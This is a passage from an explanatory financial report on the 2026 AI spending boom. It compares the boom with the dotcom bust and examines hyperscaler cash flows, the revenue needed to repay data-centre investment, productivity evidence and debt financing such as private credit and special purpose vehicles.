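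The power applies to financial companies, so the office would have to get information about the AI industry from its lenders. It could ask a private credit fund how much it has lent to CoreWeave, at what interest rate and against what collateral, but it could not make CoreWeave answer. This limit matters little for judging systemic risk, since the main uncertainty is about the lenders.

Warren and her fellow Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on 10 June that would make the office use this power. The US Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) would give the director 180 days to order financial companies to report what they hold in AI-related debt and shares. The companies would have to report each debt's borrower, size, interest rate, term and collateral, and the borrower's total debts, including any off its balance sheet.

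The director could exempt small companies, such as banks with less than $10 billion in assets and firms with less than $500 million at stake in AI. Under the US Senate's text, the council's chair would have to publish a report within a year of the bill becoming law on how a severe fall in AI debt and shares could threaten the financial system. The report would also have to cover indirect exposure. A bank that has never lent to a data centre may be exposed through large loans to a fund that has, and it might not find out until the fund stops paying.

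The council would then have to recommend remedies to regulators and Congress, which it can already do if it chooses. Regulators can decline such recommendations but must explain why.

Most of the bill therefore turns existing powers into duties with deadlines. One new provision would give the unredacted data to the senior members of both parties on the two congressional finance committees. Lenders could reasonably object that this puts their commercial secrets at risk. The bill also seems to require only one round of reporting, and the figures would soon be out of date in a market growing this fast.

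The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, where Warren leads the Democratic minority and the Republican Tim Scott is chairman. It does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. The Treasury can start collecting the data without the bill.

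## Is the AI boom different from the dotcom bubble?

Bessent told investors in October that the AI boom was no Pets.com. The comparison is not very useful, because Pets.com failed mostly for different reasons than the rest of the market fell.

### What happened to Pets.com

Pets.com began selling pet food and supplies online in February 1999. Amazon invested early and later became its largest shareholder. On 11 February 2000, a month before the stock market peaked, the company sold 7.5 million shares to the public at $11 each and received about $75 million after costs.

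The company sold its goods for less than they cost. In the last three months of 1999, its sales were $5.2 million and the goods cost it $11.6 million, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2000). It spent another $30.7 million on marketing and sales staff, or nearly $6 for each dollar of sales. Much of the advertising featured a sock-puppet dog that became far more popular than the shop.

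By the second quarter of 2000, the goods cost the company only a fifth more than customers paid for them, and the quarterly loss had fallen from $42.4 million to $24.1 million. But the company had $37.2 million in cash at the end of June, which would last less than five months at that rate of loss.

Pets.com closed a little over four months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Pets.com Rolls Over, Prepares to Shut Down* reports that managers had asked more than 50 companies to invest in it or buy it, and none would. On 7 November they dismissed 255 of the 320 staff. The shares ended the day at 22 cents, and Amazon valued its 30% stake at nothing. Accumulated losses had reached $146.6 million by the end of September.

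Other internet shops failed that year, but Pets.com was the first publicly traded one to shut down completely. Korn Ferry, a recruitment firm, attributes Pets.com's fame as the "poster child for tech excess" to Amazon's backing, the IPO and the advertising. The idea was sound, since Chewy later built a large business selling pet supplies online.

### The size of the bust

Pets.com was a very small part of the dotcom bubble. At their highest price of $14, its shares were worth about $400 million in total. By November 2000, 280 internet companies had together lost $1.75 trillion of market value, according to Korn Ferry. That is more than 4,000 times Pets.com's peak value.

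The Nasdaq fell 78% before reaching its low in October 2002. To recover, it had to rise to about four and a half times that low, which took until 2015. The 2001 recession was short, but the telecoms industry suffered for longer because it had built with borrowed money.

Telecoms companies had laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that WorldCom's internet division said was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, worked out that traffic was really doubling about once a year, which was still very fast but several times slower than the companies had prepared for.

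Much of the cable stayed unused and the price of capacity collapsed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, followed in July with about $41 billion of debt. It was then the largest bankruptcy in US history, and WorldCom's lenders lost heavily.

### Prices and profits, then and now

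Investors usually judge a share's price against the company's profit. The forward price-to-earnings ratio divides the price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. By this measure, the S&P 500 was much cheaper in November 2026 than in March 2000, when the ratio reached its dotcom peak, according to figures from the data firm FactSet, carried by Publicnow.

The S&P 500 had also become cheaper relative to expected profits during the year. On the day Bessent spoke, Yardeni Research calculated that profit forecasts had risen by 31% since January and the index by 13.3%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). By 5 November, forecasts were up 34% and prices 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, calls this an "earnings-led bull market".

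Valuations have changed most for technology shares. Estimates of the sector's forward price-to-earnings ratio at the dotcom peak range from 50, in The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*, to 58, from a strategist quoted by The Wealth Advisor. In November 2026 the sector was cheaper than the S&P 500 as a whole for the first time since 2017, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). The sector includes Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but the index puts Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in other sectors.

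Another ratio, popularized by the economist Robert Shiller, is less reassuring. It divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so one very good year has little effect. By this measure, shares are almost as expensive as they were at the dotcom peak, according to figures from ETF Trends for the peak and The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026) for November.

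The market also depends more on a few companies. Technology's share of the S&P 500 was well above dotcom levels by June, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*, reports that the ten largest companies, eight of them essentially technology firms, made up more than 41% of the index's value but earned 33% of its profits. However, very few large technology companies lose money. Interactive Brokers published a count for the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange.

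| | Dotcom peak | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit of the leading equipment supplier | Cisco: $2.7 billion | Nvidia: $120 billion |
| Loss-making companies in the Nasdaq-100 | About 20 | 1 (2025) |
| S&P 500 price / forecast profit | 24.4 | 17.7 (November 2026) |
| Technology sector price / forecast profit | 50 to 58 | Lower than the whole index's (November 2026) |
| S&P 500 price / ten-year average profit | 44 | About 39 (November 2026) |
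| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | 25% | 41% (June 2026) |
| Source of funds | Share sales and borrowing, often by companies with no profits | Mostly the largest companies' own cash, with fast-growing debt |
| Use of new capacity | Most new long-distance fibre unused | Large cloud companies short of capacity (late 2025) |

The two ratios for the S&P 500 lead to different conclusions because one uses forecast profits and the other uses past profits. If the forecasts are right, the market's valuation is fairly ordinary. If the forecasts fell back to their January level and prices didn't change, the forward ratio would be about 23.7 (17.7 × 1.34), almost the level of March 2000.

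Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, thinks analysts' profit forecasts are the clearest sign of a bubble. According to Lichtenberg, Lamont calculated that since 1985 analysts have predicted profit growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, but actual growth has been about 7%. In June 2026 the long-term forecast was 20.2% a year, above the 18.6% of 2000. Over five years, profits would grow to 2.5 times their starting level at 20.2% a year, but only 1.4 times at 7%.

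Lamont took the 20.2% from Ed Yardeni, who sees soaring profits as a reason to buy. So far, company results support Yardeni's view. In the third quarter of 2026, S&P 500 companies reported their second-highest profit margin in more than 15 years, according to FactSet (2026), and profits at the seven biggest technology companies grew more slowly than at the rest of the index. This suggests that the gains are not confined to a few AI favourites, although margins this close to a record could also fall a long way.

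Share prices have risen much less than in the 1990s. The Wealth Advisor's strategist, Buchbinder, calculated that the Nasdaq-100 had gained a little over 140% since the launch of ChatGPT, compared with 1,090% from the arrival of the web browser company Netscape to the peak in March 2000. The AI boom is milder than the dotcom bubble by most measures of price, but it could still be a bubble, since the dotcom bubble was one of the most extreme in history.

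### Cisco and the argument from profits

Bessent's argument about profits distinguishes AI companies from Pets.com but does little to distinguish them from Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic. Cisco earned $2.7 billion in the year to July 2000 and was briefly the world's most valuable company. At its peak in March 2000, a share cost about $80, more than 100 times forecast profit per share, according to Webull.

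Many of Cisco's customers were telecoms companies and internet start-ups that were spending investors' money, and they stopped ordering when the funding stopped. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of equipment and parts it could not sell, and it lost about $1 billion in the year to July 2001. It was profitable again the following year, but by October 2002 its shares had lost almost 90% of their value.

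Cisco's shares didn't close above their 2000 peak until December 2025. By then its yearly profit per share had grown about sevenfold, from 36 cents in 2000 to $2.55. Investors in 2000 were right that Cisco would survive and that the internet would need its equipment, but they paid too much for the shares. Those who bought at the top waited 25 years to get their money back, apart from some dividends.

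Nvidia is today's closest equivalent to Cisco, and its shares are far cheaper relative to forecast profits than Cisco's were in the dotcom bubble, though this isn't true of all AI shares. According to INDmoney's *Is AI Bubble the Next Dot-Com Bubble?*, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, traded at 96 times forecast profit in May 2026. But Nvidia's profits, like Cisco's, come from its customers' investment spending, and accounting rules make that spending look especially good while it is growing.

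Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that cost Nvidia $3 billion to make. Nvidia records a $7 billion profit immediately. The buyer spreads its cost over the chips' expected life, say five years, and records a $2 billion expense in the first year. Together, they report $5 billion of extra profit before anyone has paid to use the chips. If the cloud company buys no more chips the next year, Nvidia makes no further profit from it but the buyer still records a $2 billion expense, so their combined profit is reduced by $2 billion unless the chips have begun to earn money.

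The profits in the forward ratio are therefore real, but some of them depend on the boom continuing. The hyperscalers, which run the largest data centres, are less exposed than Nvidia. They also earn money from advertising, online shopping and ordinary business software, so they could stop building data centres and remain very profitable.

AI developers don't have those older businesses to fall back on. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was not yet profitable in October 2025, while the chipmakers supplying the industry were earning a great deal. It also cited an Oxford Economics estimate that only 4% of technology and telecoms companies in the S&P 500 were losing money, compared with 12% just before the dotcom bubble burst. But that comparison leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which grew very large without listing its shares. Pets.com, by contrast, went public a year after it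 opened. ETF Trends argues that the speculative excess has moved into private markets, where it is harder to see.

Benjamin Horne, a software engineer whom Lichtenberg quotes, says OpenAI and Anthropic sell computing at steep discounts, and that much of the demand would vanish if customers paid the full cost. His criticism recalls Pets.com, but Lichtenberg's article gives no financial accounts to support it. An important difference is that the cost of running a given AI task has fallen very quickly, unlike the cost of shipping pet supplies. Falling costs will help the developers only if competition doesn't push their prices down just as fast.

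Bessent described the leading AI companies as among the most profitable anywhere. That is true of Nvidia and the hyperscalers, but not of some of their most important customers.

### The argument from insiders' wealth

Bessent also relied on the beliefs of the people who built these companies. He said they had 99% of their wealth in the companies, according to 龙. A founder can reach 99% without ever deciding to make a huge bet. Suppose he has $10 million in his company's shares and $10 million in other assets. If the shares rise a hundredfold and nothing else changes, he has $1 billion in shares and $10 million elsewhere, so 99% of his wealth is in the company.

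His choice not to sell is some evidence of confidence, but founders have other reasons to keep their shares. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025 and had about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Selling them would weaken his control. American founders also owe tax on their gains when they sell, and can avoid it by borrowing against the shares instead.

In the telecoms bust, some executives kept their shares and others sold. Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, kept most of his and borrowed heavily against them. When the price fell and his banks wanted their money, WorldCom gave him about $400 million in loans and guarantees. He lost his fortune and later went to prison for the company's accounting fraud. His belief in WorldCom may have been sincere at first, but his large stake also gave him a strong reason to hide bad news. Gary Winnick,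 the founder of Global Crossing, sold more than $700 million of shares before his company failed.

Industry insiders also backed Pets.com. Amazon invested in it several times, and few people in 1999 knew more about selling things online than Amazon's managers.

Insiders' trades are a better guide than their wealth, and US law requires senior executives and directors to report their trades within two business days. In the published accounts of his remarks, Bessent cited none of these filings. The best-known sales of 2025 were modest. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sold about $1 billion of shares, less than 1% of his holding, under a prearranged plan. That supports Bessent, although it is weak evidence of what other insiders did in 2026.

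Share issues offer some indirect evidence for 2026, because managers like to sell new shares when they think the price is good, and a flotation lets founders and early investors start cashing in. In May, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for US flotations in 2026 from $160 billion to $225 billion, as Lichtenberg reports. It expected companies to issue $675 billion of shares in total. That is only about 1% of the market's value, so insiders were not rushing to sell, but more of them were doing so.

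Ray Dalio is more worried about a bubble than Bessent is. He founded Bridgewater, the hedge fund whose chief executive interviewed Bessent. In June he told Bloomberg that his bubble indicators were close to but still below their 1929 and 2000 levels. He thinks bubbles usually burst when investors have to sell assets to pay debts or taxes. Ebbers believed in WorldCom, but he was in that position because he owed his banks money.

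### Why "not Pets.com" doesn't settle the systemic question

Bessent could be right that there is no systemic problem even if the AI boom were exactly like the dotcom bubble, because banks kept lending through the dotcom bust. By rejecting the comparison, he answers the charge that AI shares are overpriced, but he doesn't show that the financial system is safe. The differences between the two could make this boom safer or more dangerous.

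High profits have also been a poor guide to systemic risk. Lehman Brothers reported a record profit of $4.2 billion for 2007 but went bankrupt in September 2008 because of its heavy short-term borrowing.

Bessent has a good reply, which is that the companies leading this boom can absorb large losses. Suppose a data centre that cost $10 billion to build attracts no customers. If a start-up borrowed the money, it defaults and the lender takes the loss. A hyperscaler that earns $100 billion a year can repay the lender out of other income, and the loss falls on its shareholders, most of whom can bear it. Nvidia earns in about half a day what Pets.com lost in its whole existence. A boom led by such companies can survive mistakes that would have bankrupted most of the builders of the 1990s. The Treasury's own analysts accepted that strong balance sheets could soften a bust.

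This argument is much better than the one about Pets.com because it gives a reason why losses might not spread. But it applies only to debts that the profitable companies must repay. Neoclouds and AI developers must repay their own loans, and a hyperscaler in difficulty may protect itself by renting less computing power from neoclouds and investing less in AI developers. Hyperscalers also become less able to absorb losses as their spending grows relative to their income, and by October Meta was already spending more than its business brought in.

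## Can AI earn enough to repay what is being spent?

Like Meta, most of the biggest builders of AI data centres were profitable by the autumn of 2026 but spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Bessent's point about profits was still true, but those profits no longer covered their spending. What the new data centres earn will largely determine whether the shares are overpriced and whether the lenders who financed construction will be repaid.

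### What the companies plan to spend

Four hyperscalers and Elon Musk's SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, plan to spend up to $828 billion combined in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

| | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion (twelve months to September) |
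| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion (third quarter) |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive (third quarter) |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion (third quarter) |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Negative (third quarter) |

Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), and SpaceX builds rockets and runs the Starlink internet service. But the total also leaves out many companies that are spending on AI. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies, including Oracle and ByteDance, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

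Other forecasts for 2027 are lower, partly because they cover fewer companies. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites analysts' estimates of $404 billion for 2025, $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027. Alphabet's spending alone may rise from $200 billion to $300 billion. 龙 reports that Amazon has given no figure for 2027 but expects a significant increase.

JPMorgan expects global AI investment to reach $5.5 trillion by 2030, including $900 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026). The $5.5 trillion appears to be a running total. If it starts in 2026, it leaves an average of about $1.15 trillion a year for 2027 through 2030, which would mean JPMorgan expects spending to level off soon.

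### Why profitable companies run short of cash

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure. Meta's fell from $10.63 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.12 billion a year later, its first cash burn in more than a decade, according to Reuters' *Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites* (2026).

Meta's free cash flow fell because investment grew much faster than the cash from its main business. Gerut reports capital expenditure of $19.4 billion in the earlier quarter and $34.9 billion in the later one. Adding free cash flow back to those figures gives cash from operations of about $30.0 billion and $32.8 billion, so the business produced 9% more cash while investment rose by 80%. Free cash flow had almost turned negative in the second quarter, when operations brought in $31.86 billion and only $784 million was left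 after investment, according to Meta (2026).

Meta reported a profit of $9.9 billion for the third quarter, even after a charge of about $10 billion for a legal settlement. It paid for its new chips at once but will deduct their cost from profit gradually, through a yearly charge called depreciation. When investment is growing fast, most of the cost is therefore deducted from later years' profits. Meta (2026) warned in its January results that infrastructure costs, including higher depreciation, would cause most of that year's growth in expenses.

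Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). SpaceX invested $19.6 billion in the quarter, more than its revenue of $14.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

Microsoft was the exception. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive for the financial year ending in June 2027. Outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, which helped a little by keeping Microsoft's spending below plan. Hood expects capital expenditure to rise from $45.2 billion to more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

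A company like Amazon has negative free cash flow because it chooses to invest more than its operations bring in. Those operations brought in $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). If Amazon had halved its investment, it would have had more than $60 billion left over. Pets.com could not have generated cash by investing less, because it lost money on the goods it sold.

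But the choice narrows as companies sign contracts. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). The rating agency S&P expects the combined free cash flow of the five companies and Oracle to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029 (界面新闻, *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元*, 2026). Until then they will have to draw on savings or raise money from investors.

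### How much revenue would be enough

A rough calculation gives an idea of what the new equipment has to earn. The assumptions here are illustrative.

Suppose that half of the $828 billion goes on chips and other equipment that lasts 5 years, and half on buildings and power systems that last 20. Depreciation is then about $83 billion a year on the equipment and $21 billion on the buildings, or $104 billion in all. The people who put up the money also want a return, and 8% on $828 billion is about $66 billion. Suppose, finally, that electricity, staff and other running costs take half of all revenue, which leaves a margin of 50% before depreciation. Then

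$$\text{revenue needed} = \frac{\text{depreciation} + \text{return}}{\text{margin}} = \frac{\$104\text{ billion} + \$66\text{ billion}}{0.5} = \$340\text{ billion a year}$$

This is revenue beyond what the companies would have earned without the investment, and the calculation does not account for tax. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Revenue needed each year |
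|---|---|
| None | $340 billion |
| Chips last 3 years | $450 billion |
| Chips last 7 years | $292 billion |
| Three-quarters of the money goes on short-lived equipment | $402 billion |
| Margin of 60% before depreciation | $283 billion |
| One-fifth of the spending is not for AI | $272 billion |

Whether AI can repay the spending depends most on how long the chips stay useful, which nobody knows yet. A chip may run for seven years, but its owner can't charge as much for it once newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Companies disagree about how long a life to assume. In early 2025 Amazon cut its assumption for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half.

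Assuming an even split between chips and buildings may also be too optimistic, since Hood said about three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter went on short-lived assets, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). The 50% margin, however, may be too low, since Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit even after depreciation.

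The example also overstates the revenue needed, because it charges 8% on the full $828 billion every year. The companies recover part of the cost each year, so the return is due on a shrinking balance, as with a mortgage. Recovering the whole cost with 8% interest in equal yearly payments would take about $292 billion of revenue a year.

These figures cover only 2026 spending. If the companies invest $1.2 trillion in 2027, they would need about $490 billion more a year under the same assumptions, because they will still have four years of costs to recover on the chips bought in 2026. The total would be more than $800 billion a year.

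### What AI earns now

The clearest sign of demand is the growth of cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. AWS's revenue rose by 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years (Bishop, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*, 2026). Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion. Google Cloud more than doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

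Together the three took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, a yearly rate of $157 billion. That is less than half of $340 billion, and some of it came from cloud services unrelated to AI. But the comparison is unfair to the companies, because much of what they bought in 2026 was not yet in use by September.

Amazon offers a fairer test because it reports both its investment and its cloud revenue, though the investment figure includes warehouse robots, which AWS doesn't have to pay for. Amazon invested $128 billion in 2025, which on the assumptions above requires about $52 billion a year of extra revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's annualized revenue was $52 billion higher than a year earlier, so on this rough measure the 2025 investment is earning enough to repay it.

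Earning 8% will be harder for Amazon over the next two years. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% a year would raise yearly revenue from $184 billion to about $361 billion, a gain of $177 billion. Growth of 25% a year would add only about $104 billion. If Amazon invests $220 billion in both 2026 and 2027, it needs a gain of about $180 billion to earn its 8%, so Jassy's forecast would have to come true. Amazon has already told investors that it will spend significantly more than $220 billion in 2027.

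There are good reasons to take the forecast seriously. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. AWS's backlog (work contracted but not yet delivered) was $578 billion, according to 龙. Microsoft's equivalent figure for business customers was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Hood said demand still exceeded what Microsoft could supply. In 2000, by contrast, most of the telecoms companies' fibre lay unused.

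Meta and Google also earn money by using AI to choose which advertisements people see, but this money isn't counted as AI revenue. Meta's third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year before. Some of that increase came from AI, but outsiders can't tell how much.

The companies that develop the models have grown even faster than the cloud providers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of November 2026. Its revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after growing by about 144% in the second. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Revenue still covered about 97% of its operating costs, so Anthropic was not selling its product far below cost in that quarter.

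There is less public information about OpenAI's finances. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that its revenue had passed a yearly rate of $20 billion in 2025, but that figure is too old to be a good guide to the autumn. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its accounts provide weak evidence of how the company is doing. The investment reduced Microsoft's quarterly profit by $3.1 billion in 2025 and increased it by $0.2 billion a year later. The improvement could reflect smaller losses at OpenAI or a change in the value of the stake.

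### Counting each dollar once

Adding Anthropic's $17 billion to the revenue of the cloud companies would count some of the money twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Microsoft $60 for computing. Together the two companies report $160 in revenue, although only $100 came from outside the industry. If Microsoft had rented the computers from another company for $40, the total would be $200.

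Such payments are common. Herrera reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it. That is nearly $7 billion a year from one customer, or about 5% of Azure's current revenue. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, including payments from Anthropic and Google for leased computing power, according to Gerut.

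Cloud revenue is the right measure for Amazon or Microsoft over the next year, because the owner of a data centre recovers its cost as long as somebody pays the rent. Over a longer period, the industry as a whole depends on what outside customers pay. When an AI developer runs at a loss, its investors pay part of the rent, and they may stop. A backlog has the same weakness, since a developer's ability to keep a promise to buy computing in 2032 depends on its own sales that year.

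A company's AI products can also take revenue from its existing business. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, whom Gerut quotes, described investors' fear as "AI cannibalizing the franchise", meaning that people ask a chatbot instead of clicking on search advertisements. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied in effect that AI was bringing in more searches, and that their number was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Both may be right, because a search that ends with an AI answer may earn less. Any AI revenue that only replaces lost advertising revenue does not help repay the investment.

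### Is AI making workers more productive?

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. Bessent argues that AI will set off a productivity boom like that of the late 1990s, when productivity grew about 2.8% a year.

The figures don't yet show productivity growth speeding up as businesses adopt AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth at 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of the previous two years and equal to the average since 1947. That was faster than the 1.5% average of 2007 to 2019, and AI may have contributed to the difference, but the national figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

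The difference between 2.1% and 2.8% sounds small. In an economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year, it would be worth about $900 billion a year by the fourth year, if people worked the same hours. A repeat of the late 1990s would therefore create enough new wealth to pay for the 2026 data centres, provided that AI companies could collect more than a third of it. (They also sell abroad, which makes the task easier.)

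Studies of programmers show why large gains at one stage of the work can add up to much less at the end. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is strong evidence that the extra code was usable, but weaker evidence that it was useful, because employees who have to double a number will look for changes to propose.

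The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps. A 30% rise in releases would still be a remarkable gain if the new software were as valuable as the old, but the downloads suggest it wasn't.

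AI companies charge for much of their service by the amount of text and code their models process, so they earn money on the 180%, while customers benefit only from what reaches the users. Customers may accept this for a year or two while they learn to use the tools, but after that they will probably compare the bill with the results.

Bessent could reply that new technologies take time to pay off, and there is precedent for this. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the statistics improved about eight years later. A similar delay would be fine for the country but bad for whoever bought the chips, because chips bought in 2026 would be scrapped several years before a productivity boom in 2034.

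### Who keeps the gain

Even if AI makes the economy much more productive, the companies that built the data centres may not receive much of the gain, because competition tends to pass it on to others. If one accounting firm uses AI to do an audit in half the time, it can keep the saving as profit. Once all its rivals do the same, the firms cut their fees to win clients, and the clients get most of the gain. The AI companies' share depends on how much they can charge the accountants, which depends on how easily the accountants can switch to another model.

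Jassy expects switching to be easy. He told investors that within two or three years there would be six to eight leading models of similar quality, and that most businesses would use several, sometimes in the same application. Amazon would do well, since it rents computing to model developers and sells access to many models. But the developers would be in a price war, so they could afford to pay Amazon less for computing.

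In a 2004 study of the American economy from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2% of the total benefit of their innovations, and consumers received most of the rest. The figure is an average over half a century, long enough for many patents to expire and imitators to catch up, so AI companies may well keep more in their first years. But to collect a third of the gains from a productivity boom, they would need a share about 17 times as large as Nordhaus's estimate.

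In 2026, the companies that earn the most from AI own something scarce. Nvidia has the best chips, and the large cloud companies have computing capacity that customers can't get enough of. Their high margins depend on that shortage, which their investment plans for 2027 would help end.

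## How is the building paid for, and how could losses spread?

If that shortage ends and the price of computing falls, some of the people who financed the data centres may not get their money back. Who loses, and whether the losses hurt anyone else, depends on how the builders raised the money.

### Cash, bonds and new shares

The largest builders still pay for most of their data centres with cash from their other businesses. Cash from Amazon's operations covered about four-fifths of its investment in the twelve months to September 2026. Paying with cash is the safest kind of finance for everybody else, because only Amazon's shareholders lose money if one of its data centres turns out to be worthless.

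Companies raise most of the rest by borrowing. New debt for "advanced computing", the Federal Reserve's term for the AI build-out, passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, takes these figures from the Fed's November report on financial stability. This borrowing made up about 31% of the year's new debt from investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade companies are those that rating agencies think unlikely to default.)

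Other counts are lower because they cover less. Goldman Sachs had counted $489 billion by July, about 40% of it issued by the big cloud companies themselves, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). The Bank of England looked only at the big cloud companies' AI bonds and expected them to exceed $305 billion for the year, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Fed's total also leaves out some debt. It includes bonds sold only to large institutions but, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), excludes private placements in which a borrower deals directly with a few investors.

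Some of these borrowers are much safer than others. In October Microsoft was planning to raise about $25 billion in its first US investment-grade bond sale for more than nine years, according to Reuters. Microsoft's business still brings in more cash than it spends, so its lenders have little reason to worry. By July, Oracle's long-term debt had risen from $96 billion to $149 billion, and the company had only $31.3 billion in cash. 中财网 reports that the rating agency S&P has cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

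Meta also plans to sell shares to raise a record $97.5 billion, about a seventh of what Goldman expected all US companies to raise this way in 2026. The new Class C shares carry no votes, Reuters reports, so Zuckerberg can raise the money without weakening his control. Existing shareholders give up part of Meta's future profits, but Meta never has to repay the money. However, share sales work best when investors are optimistic. Meta would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount if its share price halved.

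### Private credit and special purpose vehicles

Builders that can't raise enough in public markets, or would rather not, turn to private credit. Goldman put private-market data centre deals at nearly $200 billion between early 2025 and July 2026, according to 中财网. In January 2026, funds run by the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing that helped a fund run by another firm, Valor, buy $5.4 billion of Nvidia chips and other equipment, which it leased to xAI. Private lenders can agree unusual terms like these quickly. They also often keep a loan until the borrower repays it, so the loan may never have a market price that would show whether it is going bad.

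Valor's fund bought the equipment so that xAI didn't have to. Companies often do the same for whole data centres with a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the asset and borrows against it. Meta used one for its campus in Louisiana, forming a joint venture in October 2025. Funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Bond investors lent about $27 billion, and the largest was the fund manager Pimco. Meta rents the campus on initial four-year leases with options to extend.

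The short leases keep most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet. But the bonds last more than 20 years, and few investors would lend for that long with only four years of rent committed. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee. If it leaves in the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference up to a limit. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a small newsletter that works from company filings, puts Meta's guarantees at up to $28 billion. Meta has recorded no liability for the Louisiana guarantee because it thinks payment is not probable.

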